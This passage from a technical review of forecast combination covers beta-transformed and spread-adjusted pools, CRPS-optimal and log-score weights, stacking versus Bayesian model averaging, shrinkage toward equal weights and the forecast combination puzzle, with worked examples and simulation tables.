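The values 0.78 and 1.5 are realistic. In a simulation with three calibrated forecasters, Gneiting and Ranjan estimated c at 0.78, α at 1.49 and β at 1.44. For temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, they estimated c at 0.77 and both α and β at 1.47.

### Flexible dispersion

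Gneiting and Ranjan call a combination rule flexibly dispersive for a given class of forecasts if, for any distribution of the outcomes and any component forecasts from that class, some setting of the rule's parameters gives the combined forecast a neutral spread. A neutral spread means a PIT variance of exactly 1/12.

No choice of weights can correct the linear pool when its components are all too wide. The spread-adjusted pool can handle that case, but it fails when every component is far too high, so that almost all outcomes fall below all the medians. Changing c doesn't move the medians, so almost all PIT values stay below ½. Numbers confined to a range of length ½ have a variance of at most 1/16, less than the 1/12 of a uniform distribution on [0, 1].

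The beta-transformed pool has the property, provided that the distributions are continuous and the components together cover the same range as the outcomes. The proof keeps the weights fixed and takes α and β to extremes. When both are very small, the beta distribution concentrates near 0 and 1, and its CDF is nearly flat in between. If it is flat at ½, every PIT value is close to ½ and the variance is close to 0. When both are very large, the beta distribution concentrates around one point. If that point is the pool's CDF at the median outcome, half of the PIT values are near 0 and half are near 1, so the variance is close to ¼. The variance changes continuously with α and β, so it equals 1/12 somewhere in between. (Gneiting and Ranjan's 2011 text swaps the two limits, but its conclusion is correct.) The argument also works with equal weights, which matters when a forecaster has no grounds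 for favouring one expert over another.

Flexible dispersion doesn't imply that the beta-transformed pool will be calibrated, although *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) infers that it does. If half of a forecast's PIT values were 0.21 and the other half 0.79, their variance would be close to the calibrated value of 1/12, but the forecast's 80% intervals would contain every outcome. The definition of flexible dispersion also concerns only one fixed set of component distributions. In practice the components change with every forecast, and the same α and β must be used each time.

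### Corrections with more freedom

One beta distribution can't reproduce a PIT histogram with several humps. Bassetti and colleagues therefore average K beta transformations:

F(y) = Σₖ vₖB_{αₖ,βₖ}(Σᵢ wₖᵢFᵢ(y))

The vₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each of the K terms has its own α and β and its own set of model weights, so one model can count for more in the lower tail and another in the upper tail. K = 1 gives the beta-transformed pool. The rule uses beta distributions because mixtures of them can approximate any continuous density between 0 and 1 that has finite entropy, so with enough terms it can get close to whatever correction is needed. In the most general version, K has no upper limit, and a Bayesian prior (a Dirichlet process) lets the data determine how many terms matter. Bassetti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this version converges to the true density as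 observations accumulate. This implies full calibration in the limit, whereas flexible dispersion gives only the right variance.

*Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2024) gives another way to adjust the spread of a combined forecast. The method suits forecasts that come as samples, such as the runs of a weather ensemble. It sorts each model's sample from lowest to highest and gives each rank of these sorted values, called order statistics, its own weight. Heavy weights on the middle ranks narrow the forecast, heavy weights on the extreme ranks widen it, and extra weight on the lowest rank shifts it down.

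For continuous forecasts, the equivalent rule lets each model's weight vary with the outcome:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)fᵢ(x)

This rule is flexibly dispersive because it can reproduce any density f₀ that covers the same range as the components together. It does so by giving every model the weight f₀(x)/Σfᵢ(x), but this requires the true density, which a forecaster doesn't have. When the forecasts are samples, no weighting can put probability below the lowest member or above the highest.

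The weights are easy to fit in practice. The combined forecast is linear in the weights, so its average CRPS is a convex quadratic function of them, and standard software can reliably find the global minimum.

### Before pooling, after pooling, or both

Correcting only the pool does not distinguish biased models from wide ones. Suppose the outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the two models forecast N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). Removing each model's bias first turns both forecasts into N(0, 1), so their linear pool is exactly right. A beta transformation of the uncorrected pool can only approximate N(0, 1). Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that correcting the components first may help when their dispersions differ greatly, or when all are too wide or all too narrow, but the unpublished simulations they mention only partly support this.

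The second step is still needed after the components are corrected. The better the first correction works, the more predictable the linear pool's overdispersion becomes. For example, when Allen and colleagues combined raw Swiss wind forecasts, which were biased and too narrow, the largest fitted weights went to the lowest and highest ranks. After they post-processed each model, the weight moved to the central ranks, which narrows the pool.

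Meteorologists often do both. Baran and Lerch (2017), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, first turn a weather ensemble into several complete distributions, for example a truncated normal and a log-normal for wind speed. They then combine these with a linear, spread-adjusted or beta-transformed pool. Fitting the distributions and the pool together is sometimes possible, but it takes much more computing and makes the optimization less stable.

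A joint fit can make the same correction without a separate parameter. In the Seattle temperature example, Gneiting and Ranjan first gave each of eight weather models its own normal distribution, with standard deviations between 1.96 and 2.21 degrees, and then estimated c at 0.77. Bayesian model averaging, which fits the weights and a common spread together, gave a standard deviation of 1.57 degrees. This is 0.71 to 0.80 times the separate values, so the shrinkage is similar.

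Knüppel and Krüger centred the pool before applying a spread adjustment or a beta transformation. In their test on US inflation, centring first was significantly better than correcting the ordinary pool in some comparisons and never significantly worse.

### The cost of extra parameters

Forecasters must estimate every added parameter from past forecasts. With five component models, the linear pool has four free weights, the beta-transformed pool has six parameters and a mixture of three beta terms has 20. At each Swiss weather station, Allen and colleagues' rule needed 83 weights, one for every individual run of the three weather models, while the linear pool needed only one per model. With two years of training data, the rule still did better than the linear pool on the following year's forecasts. An epidemic forecaster with one season of weekly data is unlikely to see the same improvement.

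Wu and Griffin give an exact expression for the expected improvement in the log score from recalibration. It equals the divergence of the PIT distribution from a uniform distribution, minus its divergence from the distribution implied by the fitted correction. The first term is the largest expected improvement any correction can achieve. If the correction fits the PIT distribution worse than a uniform distribution does, recalibration makes the forecast worse. The same applies when miscalibration changes over time but the correction doesn't.

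The maximum gain is often small. If the pool's PIT values follow a beta distribution with α = β = 1.5, a perfect correction improves the average log score by 0.048. With α = β = 1.1, the improvement is 0.003, which a modest estimation error could cancel. Gneiting and Ranjan's estimates for daily S&P 500 returns were 1.10 and 1.08, close to the second case. Even with 4,133 days of training data, the beta transformation improved the log score on later data by only 0.001.

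Knüppel and Krüger had far less data. They combined two models of quarterly US inflation and estimated the correction parameters from all earlier quarters, starting with as few as ten. One quarter ahead, the log scores (lower is better) were 1.391 for the linear pool, 1.396 for the centred pool and 1.411 for the beta-transformed pool. Five quarters ahead, they were 1.669, 1.656 and 1.660. The beta-transformed pool never differed significantly from the centred pool, which has no extra parameters to estimate. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that when training data are scarce, the plain linear pool may be the best choice despite its theoretical faults.

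The corrected tail probabilities call for particular caution. For small p and α = β = 2, B(p) is roughly 3p², so the correction reduces a tail probability of 1 in 1,000 under the pool to about 3 in a million. The estimates of α and β depend mostly on ordinary outcomes, and a few years of forecasts contain almost no extreme outcomes to show whether such a large reduction is justified.

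## Mathematical results: how weights are estimated and what they can gain

Forecasters can weight all components equally or estimate the weights from past scores. For the linear pool under the CRPS, a short formula gives the possible gain from either approach.

### The gain from disagreement

The formula is the one behind the linear pool's guaranteed gain: the pool's CRPS is the average score of its components minus their disagreement D. To derive it, let eᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x) − 1{x ≥ y} be the error of component i's CDF at threshold x. The pool's error is the weighted average of these errors, and for any weights that sum to 1,

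(Σ wᵢeᵢ)² = Σ wᵢeᵢ² − Σ_{i<j} wᵢwⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)²

The step function cancels in eᵢ − eⱼ, so integrating over x gives

CRPS(pool) = Σ wᵢCRPSᵢ − Σ_{i<j} wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ = ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x))² dx and the last sum is D. With fixed weights, the formula also holds for scores and gaps averaged over many forecasts.

The pool therefore never scores worse than the weighted average of its components, which is the wisdom-of-the-crowd effect, but it doesn't always beat the best component. Suppose two models have average scores of 1.00 and 1.10, and C is 0.40. The equally weighted pool scores 1.05 − ¼ × 0.40 = 0.95, which is 5% better than the better model. If C were only 0.10, the pool would score 1.025, and a forecaster who knew which model was better would do better to use it alone. With equal weights, the pool beats the better model only if the gap between the two scores is less than C/2. If the gap is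 larger than C, no pool of the two can beat the better model.

The same arithmetic applies to adding a model to an existing pool, because the pool can be treated as a single model. Suppose a pool of four models scores 0.95, a fifth model scores 1.20, and C between the pool and the new model is 0.40. Giving the new model a weight of one-fifth produces a score of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.20 − 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.936. Adding the new model therefore improves the score from 0.95 to 0.936, even though the new model's own score is 26% worse than the pool's.

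*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to pools of UK temperature forecasts, with 80% of the weight on the better model. For forecasts two days ahead, the disagreement term was about 12% of the CRPS for a pool of the Met Office's regional model and an AI model from ECMWF, the European weather centre. It was about 9% for a pool of the AI model and ECMWF's physics-based model, which ECMWF had used to create the AI model's training data. The average score of the components still mattered more than these differences in disagreement.

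### How little the best weights add

With weight w on the better model, the two-model pool scores wS₁ + (1 − w)S₂ − w(1 − w)C. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w* = ½ + (S₂ − S₁)/(2C)

In the example this is 0.5 + 0.10/0.80 = 0.625, which gives the pool a score of 0.944. Using an equally weighted pool instead of the better model improves the score by 0.050, and using the best weights instead of equal weights improves it by only another 0.006.

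| Weight on the better model | CRPS of the pool |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.950 |
| 0.625 | 0.944 |
| 0.75 | 0.950 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 |

The curve is a parabola, so a weight that differs from w* by δ raises the loss by Cδ² above its minimum. An estimated weight above 0.75 or below 0.50 is worse than equal weights.

Most of the error in the estimated weight comes from the estimated score gap, S₂ − S₁, because C doesn't depend on the outcomes and is usually estimated more precisely. If the standard error of the gap is s, the estimated weight has a standard error of s/(2C), which worsens the score by s²/(4C) on average. The most that weighting can gain over equal weights is (S₂ − S₁)²/(4C). So estimated weights do better than equal weights on average only if there is enough data to make the standard error of the score gap smaller than the gap itself.

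Suppose the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 across forecasts. Reducing the standard error of the mean difference to 0.10 then takes 64 independent forecasts. A flu season supplies about 30 weekly forecasts for each state and horizon, and errors in neighbouring weeks are rarely independent. This shortage of data is one explanation for the forecast combination puzzle, the common finding that equal weights do as well as estimated ones.

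Krüger shows that equal weights are optimal among constant weights if all components have the same expected score and every pair has the same expected disagreement. He considers the first condition a plausible default when track records are short, forecasters come and go, or the models' relative performance changes over time. The second condition fails if some models are near-copies of each other. When the expected scores are equal, the best weights maximize disagreement. For example, with two identical models and a third that is different but equally good, the best weights are ¼, ¼ and ½.

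### Inverse-score weights

A simple way to use past performance is to make each weight proportional to 1/Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the model's average past score. This is one case of a general formula that Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, describe:

wᵢ = f(Sᵢ) / Σ f(Sⱼ)

Here f can be any function that gives better scores more weight, such as a sigmoid function of relative WIS.

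In the example, inverse-score weights are 0.524 and 0.476, and the pool scores 0.948, about a third of the possible improvement over equal weights. The weights stay close to equal, which limits the damage from estimation error, but they don't account for disagreement between the models. If two teams submit equally good models, each model gets half the weight, but if one team submits its model twice, that model's total weight rises to two-thirds.

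The choice of f can matter far more than the scores. Suppose one model's average log score is 0.1 better than another's over 100 forecasts. If the weights are proportional to exp(−average score), the better model gets a weight of 0.525. If they are proportional to exp(−total score), as in weights based on the Akaike information criterion, it gets more than 0.9999.

### The best CRPS weight in closed form

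Baran and Lerch derived a formula for the CRPS-optimal weight on the first of two models, G and H:

w = (S_H − M) / (S_G + S_H − 2M)

S_G and S_H are the models' average scores on the training data. M is the average of ∫ e_G(x)e_H(x) dx, which is large when the two CDFs tend to err in the same direction. The denominator equals C, so the formula gives the same weight as w* above. In the example, M is 0.85 and the weight is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625.

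The formula can give a weight below 0 or above 1 when one model is much better, so Baran and Lerch replace such values with 0 or 1. To save computation, they also recalculate the past forecasts with each model's current parameters. The pool then needs only one round of numerical integration, instead of one at each step of a search for the weight.

On the training data, the resulting pool can't score worse than either model. Baran and Lerch point out that this isn't guaranteed for new forecasts, where errors in the estimated weight can worsen the pool's score.

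With more than two models whose forecasts come as samples, the integrals needed to find the weights reduce to average distances. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, write the pool's CRPS as

Σ wᵢE|Xᵢ − y| − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼE|Xᵢ − Xⱼ′|

where Xᵢ is a draw from model i and Xⱼ′ is an independent draw from model j. A forecaster can compute these distances once and then try any weights.

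### Optimal prediction pools

In 2007 Hall and Mitchell proposed choosing the weights that give the pool the best log score on past forecasts. If fᵢₜ is the density that model i gave to the outcome at time t, the weights maximize

Σₜ log(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)

With enough data, the weights that maximize the pool's average log score on past outcomes also minimize its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is the expected amount by which the pool's log score falls short of the true distribution's. Geweke and Amisano (2009) worked out the properties of these weights in *Optimal Prediction Pools*.

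Estimating the weights requires only the density that each model assigned to each past outcome. The objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. At the optimum, the ratio of a model's density to the pool's density averages exactly 1 over the past outcomes if the model has positive weight, and at most 1 if its weight is zero. One way to find the weights is to start with equal ones, multiply each by its model's average ratio, and repeat until they settle.

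The ratio is large when a model gave high density to an outcome that the rest of the pool nearly missed. A model can therefore have the best score on its own and still get no weight. Geweke and Amisano give an example with three models and two outcomes:

| Forecast | Density at first outcome | Density at second outcome | Total log score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.83 |
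| Model B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Model C | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Half B, half C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.20 |

Model A is the best of the three, but any weight on it would reduce the density to below 0.55 at both outcomes. If either B or C were missing, A would have positive weight.

Geweke and Amisano also pooled six models of daily S&P 500 returns over 7,324 trading days. Three models had positive weight, and the pool's total log score was about 50 points higher than the best single model's. A model's weight was a poor guide to its contribution to the score. A Markov mixture model had the smallest of the three weights, but leaving it out lowered the pool's score by 31 points. Leaving out the model with the largest weight, a volatility model called t-GARCH, lowered the score by only 16 points, because the remaining models could more nearly replace it.

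The optimum was also very flat. When Geweke and Amisano re-estimated the weights each day using only earlier data, the total log score (lower is better) was 9,267.8, about 3 points worse than with the best weights chosen in hindsight. Equal weights on the three useful models scored 9,265.6, slightly better than the re-estimated weights. This comparison slightly favors equal weights, because identifying the three models required the whole sample. Still, there was almost nothing to gain from fine-tuning the weights, even with decades of daily data.

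Weights also cannot supply information that the components lack. In another of their examples, outcomes have mean 1 if the previous outcome was positive and −1 if it was negative. One model always forecasts a mean of 1 and the other always forecasts −1. Each has an expected log score of 1.97. The best pool scores 1.87, while a forecaster who knew the rule would score 1.42.

Weights can also be chosen to optimize scores other than the log score. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) describes how to estimate them for a general score, using 50 past forecasts from three models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 study that optimized scores for one region of the distribution, which suits someone who cares mainly about one tail. Other methods let the weights vary with the value of the outcome, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes, or with the quantile level.

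### Stacking with leave-one-out predictions

Geweke and Amisano could judge every model on outcomes that came after its forecast. But statisticians often have only one data set, which they have already used to fit the models. Choosing weights on the same data would favour models that overfit.

Stacking addresses this by testing each model on observations that it was not fitted to. Statisticians developed it for point predictions in the 1990s. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions and any proper scoring rule. With the log score, the procedure is:

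1. Leave out observation i, fit each model to the rest, and record the density p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) that model k gives to the missing value. Do this for every observation.
2. Find the nonnegative weights, summing to 1, that maximize Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖp(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)).
3. Fit each model to all the data and pool the resulting forecasts with these weights.

The second step is the same optimization as in an optimal prediction pool. The first step matters because models look better on the data they were fitted to. In *Locking and Quacking*, Yao and colleagues note that a Bayesian model always gives an observation at least as much density when it is included in the fitting data as when it is left out. The in-sample density is the arithmetic mean of the observation's density over posterior draws, while the leave-one-out density is the harmonic mean of the same values, and a harmonic mean is never larger than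 the arithmetic mean.

Fitting every model once per observation takes a lot of computation. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws, giving more weight to parameter values under which observation i is less likely. A few draws can dominate this calculation, so they smooth the largest 20% of the weights with a fitted Pareto distribution. If a diagnostic shows that the approximation is unreliable, they refit the model without that observation.

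Leave-one-out predictions are a lenient test for a time series, because the model is still fitted to observations that come after the one it predicts. Forecasting hubs avoid this problem because their teams submit forecasts before the outcomes are known. The archive therefore already contains the out-of-sample predictions that stacking requires.

### Why Bayesian model averaging settles on one model

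Bayesian model averaging (BMA) also produces a linear pool, but each weight is the posterior probability that the model is the true one:

p(Mₖ | y) ∝ p(y | Mₖ)p(Mₖ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the model's prior probability, and p(y | Mₖ) is the probability density the model assigns to all the data, averaged over its prior for the parameters. For a time series, the negative logarithm of that density is the model's total log score for forecasting each observation from the earlier ones. With equal prior probabilities, BMA weights are therefore proportional to exp(−total log score), so a model with even a small average advantage eventually gets all the weight.

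BMA ends up with a single model, which is sensible if one of the models is true. If none is, BMA still ends up with the model that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Bowman and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with outcomes from N(3.4, 1) and eight candidate models, N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). N(3, 1) is the closest to the truth, with an average log score 0.1 better than that of N(4, 1). After 100 observations, BMA gives one of these two models more than 95% of the weight in about 85% of samples. In about 10% of all samples, the model with that weight is N(4, 1), the worse one. BMA can thus give nearly all the weight to one model when the data barely distinguish it from another.

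With unlimited data, BMA puts all its weight on N(3, 1), and its expected log score is 0.080 worse than that of the true distribution, N(3.4, 1). Stacking puts about 0.62 on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1), and its expected log score is only 0.011 worse. Stacking can't recover the true distribution exactly, because any mixture of these models is wider. In 500 simulated repetitions, Yao and colleagues found that stacking had the better log score except at extremely small sample sizes.

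More and more copies of N(4, 1) were then added to the list, with 15 observations in each sample. Each copy had its own prior probability, so BMA gave the copies more total weight and its forecasts got worse. Stacking's forecasts hardly changed, because the copies don't enlarge the set of possible pools.

BMA weights also depend on details of the priors that barely affect the forecasts. Suppose the data place a parameter between −1 and 1. Widening the parameter's normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 leaves the forecasts almost unchanged but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10. In one of the regression simulations, the true model was among the candidates, which should favour BMA. Most methods found the true model in large samples, but BMA did not, because of the priors on the regression coefficients.

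Stacking is less reliable with small samples. Yao and colleagues found that with fewer than five observations per parameter, the leave-one-out approximation was poor and the weights became unstable. They also tested weights proportional to exp(−total leave-one-out score), averaged over random reweightings of the data to reflect sampling uncertainty. These weights were less extreme than those without averaging and took little compute, but Yao and colleagues still recommend stacking when enough compute is available.

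### Shrinking towards equal weights

Estimated weights are noisy and equal weights don't use the evidence, so a compromise can do better than either. In the two-model example, suppose the estimated weight is right on average, with a standard error of 0.125. Its expected score is then 0.950, the same as for equal weights. A weight halfway between the estimate and ½ has a better expected score, 0.947, because it halves both the estimation error and the bias of equal weights, and the resulting loss in expected score depends on their squares. The best amount of shrinkage toward equal weights depends on how much the models differ, which the forecaster doesn't know.

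Wadsworth and Niemi control the shrinkage with a prior distribution over the weights. They combine it with past scores in a Gibbs posterior, which replaces the usual likelihood with a function of the score:

π(w | data) ∝ exp{−ηnS̄(w)} × π(w)

S̄(w) is the average CRPS of the pool over n past forecasts, π(w) is the prior, and the learning rate η sets how much the scores count relative to the prior. The combined forecast uses the posterior mean of the weights. Unlike BMA, this method scores the pool as a whole, so it has no built-in tendency to put all the weight on one model.

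The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for weights that sum to 1. With all its parameters equal to 1, every set of weights is equally likely. With all of them equal to 50, the prior is concentrated near equal weights. Applied to the two-model example with η = 1, and assuming the past averages match the values given there, the method gives the better model these weights:

| Past forecasts | Flat prior | Prior concentrated near equal weights |
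| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

After 20 forecasts with the flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is still about 0.21, a useful warning about how little the data show.

Wadsworth and Niemi prove that the posterior concentrates on the best weights as data accumulate if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the models never change and the best weights are unique. Epidemic forecasts violate at least the first two conditions. To handle changing data, Wadsworth and Niemi discount older scores by 2% per time step, so a score loses half its influence after about 34 steps. The theorem doesn't cover this discounted version.

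They also simulated 3,000 outbreaks and combined four models' forecasts of the next week's infections. The flat prior did less well than in their simpler simulations. The concentrated prior had better average scores than the flat prior, BMA and equal weights in most weeks. The flat prior did better on median scores, which suggests that shrinkage helped mainly by preventing occasional very bad forecasts. The concentrated prior's forecasts were also less well calibrated than the flat prior's, with a PIT histogram close to that of equal weights.

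Another approach adds a penalty to the quantity that the weights optimize. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) applied regularization to mixtures of density forecasts for eurozone inflation. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, developed a penalized method for point forecasts μᵢ. In its simplest form, the weights minimize

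Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where m is the centre of the current forecasts and sᵢ are target weights. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the others. The second pulls the weights towards the targets, which can be equal or based on past accuracy. Take forecasts of 9, 10 and 14, with m = 11 and equal targets. With no penalty, the weights are 0.18, 0.73 and 0.08. With λ = 10 they are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.24, and as λ grows they approach one-third each.

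Su and colleagues prove that as the number of forecasters k grows, the method's expected squared error approaches the unavoidable minimum at the rate 1/k, the same rate as the simple average. So the extra flexibility doesn't slow convergence, but the theorem doesn't show that it improves accuracy. The proof also assumes that the forecasts are independent draws from a common distribution. In practice, the forecaster who differs most from the others may have information they lack, which is why Su and colleagues include past accuracy in the penalty.

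Krüger suggests using the current forecasts in another way, by letting the weights change from one forecast to the next according to how much the components disagree. In his example of three forecasters who each see one signal, the ideal changing weights would give a CRPS of 0.81, compared with 0.96 for equal weights. But computing the ideal weights requires knowing the true distribution. When Krüger instead estimated changing weights from 125 past forecasts, the CRPS was 0.97.

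## Simulations in which the true distribution is known

Krüger could work out the ideal changing weights because he had generated the outcomes himself. With real data, a poor score might come from components that lack information, a bad combination rule or bad luck. In a simulation, an experimenter can calculate the best score possible with the components and see how far a rule falls short of it.

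### Forecasters who share a signal

Gneiting and Ranjan generated outcomes from

Y = X₀ + X₁ + X₂ + 1.1X₃ + ε

where the five variables on the right are independent and standard normal. Three forecasters all see X₀, and each also sees one private signal: X₁, X₂ or X₃. They issue the correct normal distribution given what they know. The first forecaster's distribution, for example, has mean X₀ + X₁ and variance 3.21, which is the combined variance of the three terms that this forecaster doesn't see. All three are calibrated, so any systematic error in the spread of the combined forecast comes from the combination rule.

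Gneiting and Ranjan fitted three kinds of pool to 500 cases using the log score, then tested them on another 500. A calibrated forecast has a PIT variance of about 0.083, and lower log scores are better.

| Forecast | PIT variance, test | Root mean variance, test | Log score, training | Log score, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster 1 | 0.081 | 1.79 | 2.025 | 2.018 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.086 | 1.79 | 2.017 | 2.022 |
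| Forecaster 3 | 0.085 | 1.73 | 1.956 | 1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | 1.907 | 1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | 1.871 | 1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | 1.865 | 1.886 |

The linear pool was clearly too wide, yet it beat the best forecaster by 0.070 on the test data. Correcting its spread with the beta transformation gained another 0.036. The difference of 0.006 between the two corrected pools means little, because it comes from only one training sample and one test sample.

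The set-up also determines the best achievable expected log score. A forecaster who saw all four signals would have an expected score of 1.42. No rule for combining the three forecasts can achieve an expected score better than 1.78, which is 0.36 worse, because the forecasts don't reveal how much of each mean comes from the shared signal.

The beta-transformed pool is about 0.11 short of 1.78, mostly because its centre is in the wrong place. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the forecasters' means, the best mean given all three is

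0.48m₁ + 0.48m₂ + 0.57m₃

These coefficients add up to 1.52. An average of the means includes all of X₀ but only about a third of each private signal, so the best forecast must be further from zero than the average. Weights that sum to 1 can't achieve this, and changing the spread doesn't help. Even a normal distribution with the right variance, centred on the simple average of the means, would have an expected score of 1.86.

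Even with 500 independent cases, the fitted weights partly reflected luck. The linear pool gave the third forecaster a weight of 0.53 and the others 0.21 and 0.25, with standard errors of about 0.08. The third forecaster's true advantage in log score is only 0.034, but it happened to be about 0.065 in the training data. In the test data it was 0.028.

### When no candidate model is true

In the earlier example with outcomes from N(3.4, 1) and eight wrong models, Yao and colleagues also chose the weights by the squared error of the pooled mean. The means were good but the distributions were strange, because many sets of weights give the same mean. For example, a pool of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) with mean 3.4 has a variance of 1.24, while a pool of N(1, 1) and N(8, 1) with the same mean has a variance of 12. Weights for combining distributions should therefore be chosen with a score that depends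 on the whole distribution.

The regression simulations by Yao and colleagues are closer to practice because the models have parameters to estimate. The outcome depended on 15 predictors, which together explained 80% of its variance. Each of the 15 candidate models used only one predictor, so none was the true model. They varied the sample size from 5 to 200, repeated the experiment 100 times and compared seven methods by their log scores on new data.

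Stacking appeared to do best even in small samples. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) did better than selecting one model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew, because it again converged on one model. Stacking couldn't recover the true distribution either, because the true mean adds up the effects of all 15 predictors and a linear pool can only mix forecasts that each use one.

The experiment is good evidence for stacking over BMA, but none of the seven methods used equal weights, so it doesn't show that estimating weights is worth the effort. Wadsworth and Niemi included equal weights in their three simulations, and their version of stacking generally did better than both equal weights and BMA.

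### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004 for the finding that equal weights often outperform estimated ones. Most research on the puzzle concerns point forecasts judged by squared error, but the main argument also applies to predictive distributions.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. When two forecasts are equally good and equal weights are therefore optimal, estimated weights differ from ½ only because of noise. They raise the mean squared error by roughly the average squared difference between the forecast combined with estimated weights and the simple average. Smith and Wallis support this explanation with a small simulation and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They conclude that the simple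 average's advantage in that study was too small to matter in practice.

The argument also works when the best weight isn't ½, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show by treating the weight as a random quantity. Let y₁ and y₂ be two unbiased forecasts, w* the best fixed weight on the first and V the error variance it gives. If an estimated weight ŵ is right on average and independent of the forecasts, the error variances are

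Estimated weight: V + Var(ŵ) × Var(y₁ − y₂)

Equal weights: V + (w* − ½)² × Var(y₁ − y₂)

As with the CRPS, estimating the weight improves on equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between w* and ½. If the estimated weight is correlated with the forecasts, the combination can be biased even when both forecasts are unbiased, although this bias was negligible in their simulations.

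Claeskens and colleagues followed a design from Smith and Wallis, in which each value of a time series depends on the previous two. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other uses only the value before it. Both use the true parameters, so only the combination weight has to be estimated. The researchers estimated it from 30 observations and repeated this a million times. They compared equal weights, the estimated optimal weight, and a simpler estimate that ignores the covariance between the errors and makes each forecast's weight inversely proportional to its error variance. The table shows error variances for four versions of the series; lower is better.

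| The two forecasts alone | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Estimated optimal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 and 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the forecasts were equally good, estimating the optimal weight raised the error variance by almost 4% compared with equal weights. The two methods did equally well when one forecast's error variance was about a third larger than the other's. In the last row, estimating the weight reduced the error variance by about 16%, but the better forecast alone did nearly as well, so most of the reduction came from giving little weight to the worse forecast.

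Inverse-variance weights did almost no harm in the first row and achieved most of the gain in the last. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights. The simpler formula requires fewer estimates, and its weights vary less from sample to sample.

Estimation error can be the whole explanation only if the possible gain from the best weights is small enough for the error to outweigh it, as Wang and colleagues point out. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that combination can aim either to do about as well as the best candidate, without knowing which it is, or to beat every candidate. A method designed for one aim can do worse than the simple average when the situation calls for the other. Their remedy is to include the simple average among the candidates, which avoids much of the loss of accuracy from estimating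 weights when equal weights are hard to beat.

### Training length and the number of components

Estimating least-squares weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the error variance by a fraction of roughly (m − 1)/T, according to a standard approximation. The increase is about 3% for two forecasts and 30 outcomes, close to what Claeskens and colleagues found. It is at least 30% for ten forecasts and 30 outcomes, but only 0.2% for two forecasts and 500 outcomes. Requiring the weights to be nonnegative makes the increase smaller, which may be why stacking still worked with 15 models in the regression simulation.

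In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) study the usual two-stage procedure, which fits each model separately and then estimates the weights. They prove that in large samples, the variability of the combined forecast's expected score comes almost entirely from estimating the model parameters rather than the weights.

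As in the CRPS example, the combined score is flat around the optimal weights, so a small error δ in the weights worsens it only by an amount proportional to δ². Each model's parameters, however, optimize that model's own score rather than the combined score, so a small change in them can improve or worsen the combined score by an amount proportional to the change.

This result is compatible with that of Claeskens and colleagues, although Zischke and colleagues present it as contrary. Claeskens and colleagues fixed the model parameters and used 30 observations, so the weights were the only source of estimation error and δ² was still large. Zischke and colleagues simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 observations and estimated both the parameters and the weights. An epidemic forecaster with one or two seasons of data is much closer to the first case.

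They also prove that fitting the models and weights together gives a better expected score in large samples than fitting them separately, whenever the two procedures converge to different parameters. Their simulation agreed with the theory when it combined one model that captured the average movement of a series with another that captured its changing volatility. Joint fitting can do worse in small samples, however. In another simulation by Yao and colleagues, with three regression models and 4 to 50 observations, a jointly fitted mixture did worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long to compute. Joint fitting is also impossible for anyone who receives only finished forecasts, as forecasting hubs do.

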